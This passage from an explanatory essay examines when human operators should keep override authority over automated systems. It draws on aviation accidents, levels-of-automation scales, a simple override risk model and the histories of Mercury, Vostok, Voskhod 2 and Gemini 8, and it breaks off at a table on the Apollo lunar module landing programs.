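# When human operators should keep control authority over capable automated systems

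## What control authority is and how it can be shared

Control authority over an automated system is the power to decide what the system does next and to make that decision take effect. Since 1958, when work on the first crewed spacecraft began, engineers have had to divide that power among the crew, the automatic systems and the controllers on the ground. Airlines, shipping lines and chemical plants have had to divide it too, and lately so have users of AI agents. These agents are AI systems that take actions through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. All of these groups have to work out when a person should still be able to decide, even if a machine usually does the task well.

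Accidents are evidence against both always and never leaving control authority with human operators. In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in its rightmost engine near California, and the autopilot countered the resulting roll until it reached the limit of what it could correct. The pilot, hands off the controls and busy looking for the cause, had few signs of how much the autopilot was correcting. The aircraft pitched down, and the pilot regained control by hand only at 9,500 feet. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after a pilot followed the air traffic controller's advice instead of the sound instruction from the on-board collision-avoidance system.

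Both cases come from *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006), which collects 37 accidents from aviation, process control and other fields. One lesson, adapted from an earlier book by Asaf Degani, is that switching off the automation in an emergency has led to disaster because the manual recovery was wrong or too slow. Leaving it on has also led to disaster, because the automation was not robust enough.

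### The power to move and the power to command

Engineers use the term "control authority" in two ways. In flight control, it often means the physical ability to change a craft's motion by a meaningful amount, using thrusters, gyroscopes or control surfaces. Smithsonian magazine's *The Astronaut Question* points out that Sputnik had none because it carried nothing that could alter its trajectory. The other meaning concerns who, or what, gets to use that ability.

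The authority to command a vehicle is different from how quickly the vehicle responds. In April 2026, Victor Glover, pilot of the Artemis II flight around the Moon, steered the Orion capsule by hand and reported that it responded quickly in pitch and yaw but very slowly in roll, according to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026). He had full authority to command a roll, even though the capsule was slow to respond.

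Control authority here means the power to command. It includes both making a decision and putting it into effect, and a person can have one without the other. An astronaut who sees a cargo ship drifting off course but has no means of stopping it can decide what should happen but can't make it happen. A pilot whose stick movements pass through a computer that limits them has only part of the authority. Sim, Cummings and Smith (2008) observe in *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions* that Space Shuttle pilots were in that position even when they landed by hand. Engineers disagreed about how much the computer should alter a dangerous command.

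### How people and automation share a docking

Docking, in which one spacecraft closes slowly on another and latches on, shows most of the arrangements in use.

Under manual control, a person steers continuously. Glover rehearsed this with a spent rocket stage in place of a docking partner. An automated backflip turned Orion to face the stage, and the capsule stopped about 300 feet away. Glover then took the hand controller, closed to around 30 feet, backed off, and repeated the approach on a target mounted on the stage's side. After about 70 minutes, an automated engine burn backed Orion away, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*. Engineers call this trading control, where the person has the whole task for a while and then the computer does. Sharing control means both work on the task at the same time.

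Manual control is usually indirect. With fly-by-wire, a control system receives the pilot's hand movements as electrical signals and operates the thrusters or control surfaces. This still counts as manual control because a person chooses each movement. On SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, the pilot uses a touchscreen. During the first crewed flight in May 2020, Doug Hurley used it to prepare commands that would have turned the capsule, but did not send them to the flight computer, according to Spaceflight Now's *Dragon astronauts name their spacecraft Endeavour, complete first manual flight test* (2020). His crewmate Bob Behnken said that the screen suited flying near the space station but might be the wrong tool for ascent or re-entry.

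Crew Dragon normally flies automatically. NASA's *The SpaceX Crew Dragon* (2020) describes the craft as fully autonomous, with manual control available if needed. On the Demo-2 mission, the crew did further manual tests close to the station, then handed the capsule back to its automatic system for docking, according to the National Space Society's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Demo-2 Mission*. Hurley described the usual job as "more of a monitor of all the systems".

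The technical name for that job is supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in from time to time. Sim and colleagues divide the work into a cycle of five functions: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring the computer, intervening when the plan is complete or something goes wrong, and learning from the result. The supervisor usually divides attention among several tasks at once, which matters a good deal for intervention.

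The European Space Agency (ESA) took supervisory control further than Crew Dragon does. Its Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship of about 20 tonnes, flew itself to the International Space Station. The astronauts on the station did not pilot it. According to ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control*, they had no window facing it and watched the approach through a video camera, with a 16-button panel at hand. They could interrupt the approach with four commands: HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE and ABORT. ESCAPE sent the ship away. ABORT did the same through independent software and hardware, in case the main computers had failed completely.

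Each of those commands is an override, a human command that cancels or replaces what the automatic system is doing, rather than a takeover, in which a person assumes control from the system. The ATV crew could stop the ship or send it away but could not fly it in. Designers can grant the authority to stop a machine without granting the authority to do its job. The authority to stop it is much easier to provide because it requires no steering skill and far fewer controls.

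Several people and systems can also share control authority. If a fault appeared while the ATV was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main task was to report it to the ground, where controllers saw more data and had time to choose a response. Inside 20 metres, the crew could send the ship away themselves. The flight director in Toulouse could halt the approach even if the astronauts saw nothing wrong. According to ESA's *ATV Jules Verne docked to the ISS*, safety did not depend on a human takeover, because a separate Monitoring and Safing Unit could start a collision-avoidance manoeuvre and back the vehicle off.

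An interlock, the opposite of an override, is a device or software rule that blocks an action until set conditions are met. SpacePolicyOnline's *Crew-6 Docks After Another Hook Anomaly* (2023) describes a case from March 2023, when a Crew Dragon carrying four people stopped 20 metres from the International Space Station. The stop should have lasted a few seconds, but the capsule stayed there because a sensor indicated that one of its twelve docking hooks was out of position. SpaceX sent up a software override for the faulty sensor only after ground controllers had compared its reading with the hook's other sensors and with the current and speed of its motor, and had concluded that the hook was open as it should be. The capsule docked about two and a half hours late, and this delay was the only harm the false reading caused.

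### Ten levels of automation

Many arrangements lie between full manual control and full automation. The best-known attempt to rank them is a ten-step scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Each step gives the computer more of the task.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
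|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | A timed veto |
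| 7 | Carries it out, then always reports | Information afterwards |
| 8 | Carries it out and reports only if asked | Information on request |
| 9 | Carries it out and reports only if it decides to | Possibly nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the person both decides and acts, with varying amounts of advice from the computer. At level 5, the computer acts, but only after the person approves. The step to level 6 looks small but is probably the most important on the scale, because the computer no longer needs a reply before it acts. If the supervisor is distracted, asleep or out of radio contact, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 on, the person learns of the action only after it has happened, so they can control only what can still be undone. At levels 8 and 9, even that depends on someone thinking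 to ask, or on the computer's own rules for reporting.

A single vehicle can operate at several levels within half an hour, so assigning it one level would hide the differences. Controllers commanded the ATV to cover its last few metres only after the astronauts had authorised it, which is close to level 5, although the request passed through people on the ground. During the approach, the ATV kept moving unless someone objected, which is closer to level 6. If the safing unit backed the ATV away by itself, the crew would learn of it as it happened or just after, as at level 7.

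The numbering also varies between authors. Sheridan and Nadler's version merges levels 2 and 3 and drops level 9, leaving eight levels, so the timed veto becomes level 5 and "level 6" means informing the person after the fact. They add that no level guarantees safety and that the accidents they collected happened at different levels. A more basic criticism is that a single scale from 1 to 10 makes any increase in automation look like a loss of human control. Later researchers have therefore set the level separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. On the ATV, for instance, lasers measured the distance automatically while an astronaut measured it again with a ruler held against the video screen, so automating the measurement did not reduce the human check.

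### The Fitts list

A scale of levels describes the options but gives no reason to prefer one. The oldest systematic basis for choosing comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, now known as the Fitts list. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, at repetitive routine work, at storing information briefly and then erasing it, at deduction and computation, and at doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate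 whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Fitts and the nine other contributors warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they were right. In 2006, Sheridan and Nadler thought that machines had made considerable progress in detection, pattern recognition and information retrieval, but that induction and judgement remained elusive. AI has since become capable of much of that too.

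The main objection to the list would apply even if every entry were up to date. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automating part of people's work changes the rest of it, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA, the list's nickname, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) The ATV fits their argument. Lasers measure distance more accurately than an astronaut with a ruler, so by the Fitts rule the lasers should have the task. But the astronaut then has to watch a screen for a failure that will almost certainly not occur, which nobody in 1951 would have listed as a human strength. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related criticism that comparing people with machines encouraged engineers to make people perform more like machines.

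De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, arguing that critics have mistaken a general theory for a design manual. They think the list captures the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when the machine performs it better. They add that the more detailed methods that followed tend to be narrow in scope or to have been tested only in the laboratory. They also point out that the 1951 report already discussed boredom and inattention.

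That defence is fair as a description of who ends up doing what, but it does not extend to authority. The Fitts list ranks people and machines by how well they perform a task. A person who would perform the task worse than the machine may still be worth having as a check, provided they catch enough of the machine's failures and do not spoil too many of its successes.

### A simple model of override

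The illustrative model below, which uses invented numbers, makes that condition precise. Let p be the chance that the automation fails on a given docking. Let r be the chance that, after a failure, the human supervisor notices and recovers. Let q be the chance of a wrong intervention, meaning a human override or command that causes harm when the automation was working correctly. Each uncorrected failure and each wrong intervention counts as one loss.

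Without a human, the risk of a loss is p. With a human who can override, it is p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × q: the failures that the person misses, plus the good dockings that the person ruins. The override lowers the risk only if

p × r > (1 − p) × q.

The table shows 10,000 dockings with a fairly unreliable system and with one ten times better. In both cases, the supervisor recovers from 70% of failures (r = 0.7) and wrongly intervenes in 1% of the dockings that were going well (q = 0.01).

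| Per 10,000 dockings | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Automation fails | 500 | 50 |
| Person recovers | 350 | 35 |
| Failures left uncorrected | 150 | 15 |
| Wrong interventions | 95 | about 100 |
| Losses with override | 245 (2.45%) | about 115 (1.15%) |
| Losses without override | 500 (5%) | 50 (0.5%) |

With the same skill, this supervisor halves the risk in one column and more than doubles it in the other. The break-even point is an automation failure rate of p = q / (q + r), here about 1.4%. Below that rate, this supervisor increases the risk.

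The more reliable system needs a lower q for the override to help, because even a person who caught all 50 failures would still ruin about 100 good dockings. At p = 0.5%, the override prevents more failures than it causes once q drops below about 0.35%. ESA's designers tried to reduce wrong interventions by putting the ESCAPE and ABORT buttons under covers that the astronaut had to unscrew. Alexander Gerst, who trained for the last ATV docking, told ESA that the covers were a psychological barrier, meant to prompt the thought "do I really want to do this?" The instructors also worked on r by simulating failures repeatedly, because real ones were so unlikely that crews might grow complacent.

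A supervisor who steps in at the slightest doubt will catch more failures but also ruin more good dockings. Automatic alarms involve the same trade-off. When hazards are rare, a designer who wants few misses must accept many false alarms, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, and operators may then start to ignore the alarms. Tying the override to evidence can ease this conflict. ATV crews were to send the ship away if it left its approach corridor or its safety system had problems, and a ship outside its corridor is far more likely to have failed than a ship picked at random. The relevant p is the chance of failure given what the supervisor can see, and when one of these problems appears, it may be well above 1.4% even for an excellent machine.

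The model treats all losses as equal, but in practice they seldom are. Sending away a healthy cargo ship uses propellant and requires another attempt, while a collision could cripple the station. If a wrong intervention is only a tenth as bad as an uncorrected failure, the break-even point falls from 1.4% to about 0.14%, and the override is worthwhile again at p = 0.5%. A stop button is therefore much easier to justify when a wrong stop can be reversed. NASA's rule that crews must be able to override automation has a related exception for cases where switching to manual control would itself be catastrophic. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), a published forerunner of the model, includes these losses, the benefits of correct decisions, and separate rates of misses and false alarms for the human and the machine.

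The model also leaves out time. In Gerst's simulation the ship was closing at slightly more than 0.15 metres per second, which leaves little over two minutes for the last 20 metres. That is enough for a trained astronaut with a list of malfunctions at hand, but very little for a discussion with the ground. The model also doesn't show what happens when one fault defeats both the machine and its supervisor. A person whose display uses the same broken sensor as the autopilot will see nothing wrong, so r for that failure is close to zero however alert the person is. The ruler on the ATV screen and the separate hardware behind the ABORT button protected against this.

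The last and most awkward omission is the effect of the machine's reliability on the person watching it. The calculation holds r at 0.7 in both columns, but supervisors lose skill and attention when they seldom have to act. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator. So r is likely to fall as p falls, unless practice keeps it up. If r is 0.3 instead of 0.7, the break-even point rises from 1.4% to 3.2%.

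## The first crewed spacecraft, 1958 to 1965

The first crewed spacecraft, the Soviet Vostok and the American Mercury, could each complete a flight without help from the person inside. Mercury's engineers added manual controls that let the pilot override every major automatic event. Vostok's engineers added very few, and before the first flight they put a combination lock on the steering. Automatic systems then failed in both programs often enough to test both designs.

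### Why both craft could fly without a pilot

Both craft rode on rockets that began as missiles. NASA organised Project Mercury on October 7, 1958, and planned to launch its one-man capsule on the Army's Redstone for short test flights and on the Air Force's Atlas for orbit. Joachim Kuettner, a Redstone engineer, later contrasted missile design with aviation. In aviation, he explained, pilots are part of the machine, and their decisions probably do more than anything else to keep them safe. Missile designers had no pilot, so they had to make their controls automatic. They also had no reason to save the payload when a flight failed, since a warhead is useless anywhere but on its target.

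These rockets failed often. NASA counts malfunctions on 13 of the 37 Redstones fired between August 1953 and November 1958. NASA's *The Four Inch Flight* recounts that when engineers ignited a Redstone under an uncrewed Mercury capsule on November 21, 1960, the engine shut down after lifting the rocket four or five inches. Engineers wanted to launch the capsule without a person first, so it had to separate from its rocket, point itself, fire its retrorockets (which slow it so that it drops out of orbit) and open its parachutes automatically. The equipment that did this left later occupants with no necessary job.

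No one knew whether a person could do a job in orbit, either. Early in 1959, NASA's leaders told Congress that they first had to investigate radiation, the strain of loneliness and weightlessness, and the return through the atmosphere. By July, according to *Man-Rating the Machines*, part of a history of the programme, the engineers running Mercury thought they had dealt with most of these problems and worried mainly about the rockets. The effects of weightlessness were still uncertain, and Mercury was partly meant to determine them.

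### Passenger or pilot

The engineers also disagreed about the astronaut's role. Throughout 1959, Wernher von Braun's team at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama, which was adapting the Redstone rocket, thought of the astronaut as an "occupant" or "passenger". The Space Task Group, the NASA team in Virginia that ran Mercury, consisted largely of aeronautical engineers, who usually wanted the astronaut to be as active as possible. John Pierce, research chief at Bell Telephone Laboratories, took the opposite view because he worried that the astronaut would intervene wrongly. He said that all it would take to ruin a flight was "a skilled space pilot with his hands itching for the controls".

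Donald Slayton, one of the seven Mercury astronauts, defended the role of the pilot in an October 1959 speech to test pilots, which American Spacecraft quotes. He said some military men wondered whether a trained chimpanzee or the village idiot might do as well. He replied that people would have no place in space without the astronaut, and that pilots would soon be obsolete if non-pilots could do the work. That explains why a test pilot would want the job, but it isn't evidence that a spacecraft needed one. His better argument was that test pilots had learned to observe and analyse a machine in bad conditions.

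McDonnell, the company that built the capsule, produced firmer evidence. Its engineers coded all the probable failures on punch cards and worked out what an astronaut could do about each. By June 1960, they had found that more than a third of the failures would not show up on any instrument or warning light, though a person might notice an odd sight, sound, smell or vibration. *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, which describes this work, adds that as many as 18 failures could produce the same cues, so an astronaut might well notice that something was wrong without knowing what to do about it. Sorting out the cues took another year. Robert Voas, who ran the astronauts' training, concluded that the astronaut was "not a mere passenger" but an active controller on whom the mission's reliability depended.

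Flight controllers on the ground also had a claim to control authority. A January 1960 proposal for training them, quoted in *Management Learns Its Limits*, gave the astronaut priority by requiring that, as long as he was conscious, every ground command go through him or have his agreement.

### Who should trigger an abort

An abort ends a phase of a mission early to save the crew. During a Mercury launch, this meant firing an escape rocket to pull the capsule clear of a failing booster. The Huntsville team wanted what Kuettner called "positive redundancy", extra equipment to ensure an abort whenever the astronaut needed one. The Space Task Group wanted more "negative redundancy", extra equipment to prevent an abort unless it was essential. Its engineers feared that an oversensitive system would end good flights with "nuisance aborts", the automatic counterpart of wrong interventions.

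The two sides agreed to divide failures by how much time they left for a decision. If a failure was "catastrophic", meaning that nobody would have even seconds to make an intelligent decision, the automatic system would act. On the Redstone, it responded to failures such as extreme tilting or turning, a sudden loss of tank pressure, a loss of electrical power to the controls, and a loss of thrust just after liftoff. A fire in the capsule, a partial loss of thrust or a drift off course was "critical", because someone might be able to correct or tolerate it. These faults could not trigger the escape system automatically.

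The more complicated Atlas had its own automatic abort system. Four people could also order an abort: the test conductor, the flight director, the range safety officer and the astronaut. But the designers built delays into these manual commands and, for the period when the engines were firing, treated them as supplements to the automatic system.

McDonnell's reliability goals from August 1959 suggest why. For the launch phase, the goals were a 0.7917 probability of mission success and a 0.9963 probability of keeping the astronaut safe. At those rates, about 21 launches in 100 would fail but fewer than 4 in 1,000 would endanger the astronaut, so the escape system had to work in roughly 98% of failures. Many engineers dismissed such figures as a "numbers game". The figures' weakest point was probably the assumption, also reported in American Spacecraft, that "the reliability of the crew is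 one". In the override model, this means that the pilot recovers from every failure within his power (r = 1) and never intervenes wrongly (q = 0).

### Mercury's four control modes

In orbit, the main task was to control the capsule's attitude, the direction it pointed. If the capsule pointed the wrong way when the retrorockets fired, it would land far from the recovery ships or perhaps not come down at all.

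*The Pilot's Role During Mercury Systems Failures* (Boynton, 1964) describes a capsule with two independent sets of thrusters. Both ran on hydrogen peroxide, but each had its own fuel supply, pressurisation and thrust chambers. Two control modes used the automatic set, and two used the manual set until the last flight.

| Mode | Who steers, and how | Thrusters and fuel | Failures it could cover |
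|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stabilisation and control | The autopilot, electrically | Automatic set | An absent, busy or unconscious pilot |
| Fly-by-wire | The pilot, electrically | Automatic set | Faulty sensors or logic in the autopilot |
| Rate stabilisation and control | The pilot chooses a rate of turn and electronics hold it | Manual set | Loss of the autopilot's damping, or of the automatic set |
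| Manual proportional | The pilot, through a mechanical linkage to the fuel valves | Manual set | Loss of the automatic set or of electrical power |

Fly-by-wire and manual proportional did not share fuel or linkages, so a single fault was unlikely to disable both. The pilot could use them together for a quick response. He could also let the autopilot hold pitch and roll while he controlled yaw (the nose's movement left or right) through the other thrusters. Engineers removed the rate mode for the last flight because it was heavy and used a lot of fuel.

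The designers also made these controls easy to reach. According to Ohio State University Libraries, which holds John Glenn's notes on the design, the astronauts had asked early on for a three-axis hand controller. A pilot could work it with his right hand while hardly moving his arm, which mattered under the heavy deceleration of re-entry. McDonnell placed the other controls in a U around the sides and bottom of the panel, because an astronaut in an inflated suit couldn't reach the centre or top.

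An interlock kept the retrorockets from firing, either automatically or by ground command, unless the sensed attitude was within set limits. Only the pilot could bypass the interlock.

### What happened in orbit

The first two orbital flights that Boynton reviews, both in 1961, carried no astronaut. On each, one or more of the small thrusters failed. The capsule repeatedly drifted past its normal limits, and the autopilot used up fuel firing the larger thrusters to bring it back. The first flight completed its single planned orbit, but at that rate its fuel would not have lasted the three orbits Mercury was designed for. Controllers ended the second flight, which carried a chimpanzee, after two orbits instead of three. Boynton judges that a pilot steering by hand could have completed three orbits in both cases.

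Glenn's flight on February 20, 1962, tested that judgement. Four small thrusters in the automatic set failed, and he kept the capsule correctly oriented by hand during the second and third orbits. Without a pilot, the capsule would have run short of fuel and come down early.

Glenn also dealt with a false alarm when a faulty switch indicated that the heat shield might be loose. Straps held the retrorocket package over the shield, so mission control told Glenn to keep the package on during re-entry instead of letting the automatic sequence discard it. The shield turned out to be secure, which made the override unnecessary, but it was a small precaution. If the shield had been loose, the automatic sequence would have let it come off and the capsule would have burned up.

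Scott Carpenter's flight in May 1962 is the best case against relying on the pilot. The horizon scanner for pitch (the nose's movement up or down) developed an error. The scanners corrected the gyroscopes that fed both the autopilot and the pilot's attitude display, so the fault affected both. Carpenter could still check his attitude through the window, but because the flight plan was overfull, neither he nor ground controllers clearly recognised the problem until late in the flight. He had also used thruster fuel freely in the earlier orbits.

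Just before retrofire, Carpenter checked the automatic system again and saw a large pitch error. While hurrying to correct it, he let the capsule swing sideways. The capsule was about 27 degrees off in yaw, the direction hardest to judge through the window, when the retrorockets fired. He corrected the yaw error before the rockets stopped, but the capsule landed about 250 nautical miles (460 km) beyond its target. Boynton estimates that an empty capsule with the same fault would have missed by only about 50 nautical miles.

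That estimate assumes the empty capsule would have fired its retrorockets at all. The interlock blocked automatic firing because the false pitch readings were outside its limits, so Carpenter had to bypass it and fire by hand. The error varied, so the readings might have drifted back within limits. If they had not, the capsule would have stayed in orbit until air resistance brought it down days later, after the oxygen and power had run out. Carpenter's steering was worse than the machine's would probably have been, but his authority to fire the rockets may have saved his life. Boynton's summary goes too far in saying that the landing error would undoubtedly have been much greater without Carpenter, since that can be true only if the interlock had delayed retrofire.

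In October 1962, Walter Schirra had a much smaller problem. A partly blocked cooling valve overheated his suit, and he adjusted the valve by hand. Boynton concedes that a remote or automatic control would probably have worked too, but it would have added weight and complexity.

Gordon Cooper's autopilot failed during his orbital flight in May 1963. On the nineteenth of 22 planned orbits, an indicator wrongly showed that re-entry had begun. Moisture had short-circuited the autopilot's electronics and switched them to re-entry mode, which was useless for retrofire. The main and standby AC power supplies then failed, disabling the rest of the autopilot and the attitude display. Cooper aimed the capsule by hand, fired the retrorockets and steered through re-entry, landing about four miles from the main recovery ship. Without manual controls, the capsule would have stayed in orbit for another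 two or three days, longer than its life support could last.

Boynton concludes that the success of the crewed orbital flights was "largely dependent" on manual control. His account supports that, at least for equipment of this quality. Attitude-control faults occurred on five of the six orbital flights he reviews. Not all of them would have caused a loss, but this failure rate is far above the 1.4% break-even point in the earlier example, so even an error-prone pilot could be worth having. The review provides much less evidence about wrong interventions, because Boynton starts from equipment failures and examines how the pilot coped, which gives him little reason to count harm that pilots might have done when everything was working. He also worked for NASA, and his judgements about what would have happened to an empty capsule are estimates.

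### Vostok's combination lock

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12, 1961, ten months before Glenn, in a spacecraft with far fewer controls. The historian Slava Gerovitch compares the two instrument panels in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*.

| | Vostok | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 4 | 56 |
| Indicators | 35 | 76 |

A cosmonaut had nearly nine indicators for every switch, so he could monitor much more than he could control. In an emergency, he could only point the craft for its return and fire the retrorocket. A Mercury pilot could also separate the capsule from its booster, trigger the escape system and release the parachutes, among other tasks.

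Even those two functions worried Vostok's designers. In March 1961, two of their engineers drafted instructions that covered manual steering and retrofire. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, and his senior colleagues cut the instructions down, and restored them only after a test pilot, the leading space physician and the Air Force general in charge of the cosmonauts objected. On April 3, nine days before the flight, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked whether a cosmonaut would remain able to work and mentally stable in orbit, and Korolev had to give his personal assurance.

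The designers put a digital lock on the manual steering. They considered radioing the combination to Gagarin if he needed it, but eventually placed it on board in a sealed envelope. According to *Red Star in Orbit*, Korolev defeated the radio plan by arguing that the radio was more likely to fail than the autopilot. The book attributes the lock to the doctors, whereas Gerovitch attributes it to the spacecraft designers. Gerovitch's version seems more likely, since the leading physician wanted Gagarin to do more.

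The lock, like the covers on the ATV's buttons decades later, was meant to reduce q, the chance of a wrong intervention. A cosmonaut calm enough to open an envelope and enter a code was presumably calm enough to steer. But the lock also reduced r, because a cosmonaut in real trouble would lose time. Two people separately told Gagarin the combination before launch, evidently because they worried more about that delay than about him panicking.

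The evidence was stronger for giving Gagarin access to manual controls. *Red Star in Orbit* reports that Vostok autopilots had already broken down twice. The idea that a cosmonaut might lose his mind in orbit was a guess, because nobody had yet been there. Gagarin did not need the manual controls, but cosmonauts on later Vostok flights tested the steering successfully.

### Why the Soviet craft left less to the pilot

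Soviet engineers usually explained Vostok's automation by weight. Their rocket could lift a craft of about 4.5 tonnes, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 tonnes for the Americans, so they could carry duplicate automatic systems. Gerovitch replies that they could have used the spare weight for better manual controls instead. Boris Chertok, a leading Soviet control engineer, admitted that the later American Gemini weighed almost a tonne less than Vostok and surpassed it in every respect. Soviet designers also acknowledged that their equipment was so unreliable that they had to install spare sets. The extra capacity helped make automation acceptable, but it doesn't explain why they preferred it.

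Cosmonauts tended to blame the limits on manual control on the rocket engineers, whom they called "artillerymen", but the designers' backgrounds do not fit this explanation well. Korolev had begun by designing gliders, and two of his deputies had designed aircraft. Mikhail Tikhonravov, a rocket designer, was one of the strongest advocates of manual control and wanted Vostok's controls to be completely manual. Cosmonauts also blamed the artillerymen for what they saw as the hand controller's odd layout, but aviation specialists had designed it.

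The third explanation is medical worry. Gerovitch rejects it as a reason for automating the craft because the doctors were not pushing for automation. That seems right for Vostok as a whole, but worry about Gagarin's mental state explains the lock. That worry came from Khrushchev and the designers, and it could shape the controls without doctors' support.

Gerovitch's own explanation is that Vostok also had to serve as a spy satellite. In November 1958, the chief designers were choosing between an automatic reconnaissance satellite, which the military wanted, and two proposals for crewed craft. Konstantin Feoktistov, who led one of the crewed proposals, argued that his design could also carry a large camera and fly without a crew, and he submitted it as a reconnaissance satellite. Officials asked why a satellite with no one aboard needed voice radio, but the plan was approved. Engineers finished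 the automatic control system by early 1960 and only then began work on a manual one, partly to reassure the cosmonaut that he could get home if everything else failed.

This accounts well for the order in which the engineers worked, but not fully for the contrast with Mercury, which was also automatic first even though it didn't need to carry spy cameras. The larger difference was in what each side added afterwards. Gerovitch argues more broadly that the division of work between person and machine followed the division of power among groups on the ground. The Mercury astronauts visited the factory from May 1959 and won changes to the window, hatch, instrument panel and hand controller. Cosmonauts, who belonged to the Air Force while a separate industry designed the spacecraft, had very little say even in the design of Soyuz, Vostok's successor.

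### Voskhod 2

Soviet designers regarded the manual system as a remote backup, and they treated it as one when they adapted Vostok to carry more than one person. Drew Ex Machina's *The Mission of Voskhod 2* (2015) notes that the new couches sat at 90 degrees to the original seat. To fit the extra equipment, the designers also moved the main instrument panel, the optical sight for aiming the craft and the hand controller to the left side of the cabin.

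In March 1965, after Alexei Leonov had made the first spacewalk, he and Pavel Beliaev were preparing to return to Earth in Voskhod 2. Because of an error in its mathematical model, the automatic system registered a fault in the thrusters that turned the craft and shut them down. An interlock then blocked the retrorocket because the craft was not pointing the right way. Ground controllers ordered the crew to aim the craft by hand, which was the only option left.

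Neither man could look through the sight or work the controller from his seat, so both unbuckled. Beliaev took off his helmet, because he could not bend his neck in it, and lay across the two seats to get both hands on the controls. Leonov crawled under his own seat and held Beliaev by the torso to stop him floating up and blocking the sight. After aiming the craft, they had to return to their seats to balance it before the burn. Gerovitch puts the delay at 30 to 40 seconds, plus a few more to check the aim. At nearly 8 kilometres per second, the 30 to 40 seconds alone carried them about 230 to 310 kilometres too far. They came down in thick forest and spent two nights there before rescuers reached them.

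The crew had the authority and skill to override the automation, but the cabin made doing so hard. In the override model, r has to cover the whole recovery, including the time needed to reach the controls. An override that requires two people and a change of position is much less useful than one under the pilot's right hand. On this flight the delay left the crew waiting in the snow, but in a launch failure, with only seconds to act, it would have made the override ineffective. A ground test in which the crew wore their suits and aimed the craft from their seats would have exposed the problem.

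The investigating commission noted that the spacecraft's design prevented the crew from steering by hand without leaving their seats. It also criticised the crew for breaking the rules. According to Gerovitch, the commission dropped both criticisms from its final report, one in exchange for the other.

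## Gemini and Apollo, 1965 to 1972

Unlike the Voskhod 2 crew a year earlier, the Gemini 8 crew could reach every control they needed. But nothing in the cabin showed them which thrusters were firing, and they took a quarter of an hour to work out which of two docked vehicles had the fault. The Apollo landings of 1969 to 1972 divided control between crew and computer more finely than any earlier flight. A computer ran the engine all the way down, although people usually say that the commanders landed by hand.

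### Gemini 8

One of the main purposes of Gemini, NASA's two-person spacecraft, was to practise the docking that Apollo would need. On March 16, 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked Gemini 8 with an uncrewed Agena rocket stage, the first docking in orbit. According to NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report, Gemini VIII* (1966), the joined craft flew steadily for 27 minutes. Then a short circuit started thruster 8, one of the small engines that turned the Gemini. Scott saw on his attitude display that they were rolling at 5 degrees per second. Neither man felt the roll or heard the thruster. They were on the night side of the Earth and had just lost contact with the tracking station in Madagascar.

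Armstrong and Scott blamed the Agena, which was a reasonable guess because they had switched off Gemini's attitude control after docking, while the Agena's was still running. Scott sent a command to turn off the Agena's system, but it made no difference. Armstrong switched Gemini's thrusters back on and stopped the roll, but it returned when he let go of the hand controller.

Several things made the fault harder to find. Thruster 8 stopped for nearly five minutes, so the craft steadied for no apparent reason. The crew saw a plume from one of the Agena's thrusters when they thought its system was off. At one point they believed they were damping the rotation themselves when the Agena was doing it.

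After about 15 minutes they undocked, partly to find out which vehicle was at fault. Without the Agena's mass attached, the same thruster turned the Gemini much faster. The roll reached 30 degrees per second within 17 seconds and eventually about 300, close to one turn per second, and the crew began to feel vertigo. Armstrong turned to the re-entry control system, which used separate thrusters around the nose. It did not respond at first because the electronics behind his hand controller had lost power. The crew opened the circuit breakers for the main thrusters, which stopped thruster number 8. Armstrong then used a direct mode that bypassed the unpowered electronics, and he stopped the spin within several minutes.

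Smithsonian Magazine (2021) reports that the crew used three-quarters of the re-entry thrusters' propellant. Before the return, the gauges showed 4 pounds left in one of the two rings of thrusters and 23.5 pounds in the other. The capsule needed those thrusters to steer through re-entry after discarding the main set, so mission rules required the crew to come home at once. The planned three-day flight ended in under 11 hours, without its spacewalk and with only two of its ten experiments performed.

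Gemini 8 is good evidence for giving a crew independent backup hardware and the authority to cut off the main system, but weaker evidence for relying on the crew to diagnose faults. Telemetry recorded which thrusters were firing, but the crew had no display of that data. A light for each thruster would probably have let them find the fault while they were still docked and turning slowly.

### How the commander and the computer shared the landing

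Apollo's lunar module carried two astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface. Its guidance computer had about 36,000 words of permanent memory and 2,000 words that could change in flight. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, describes the landing programs, which he helped write at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory. Each program had a number that appeared on the crew's display.

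| Program | What the computer did | What the commander did |
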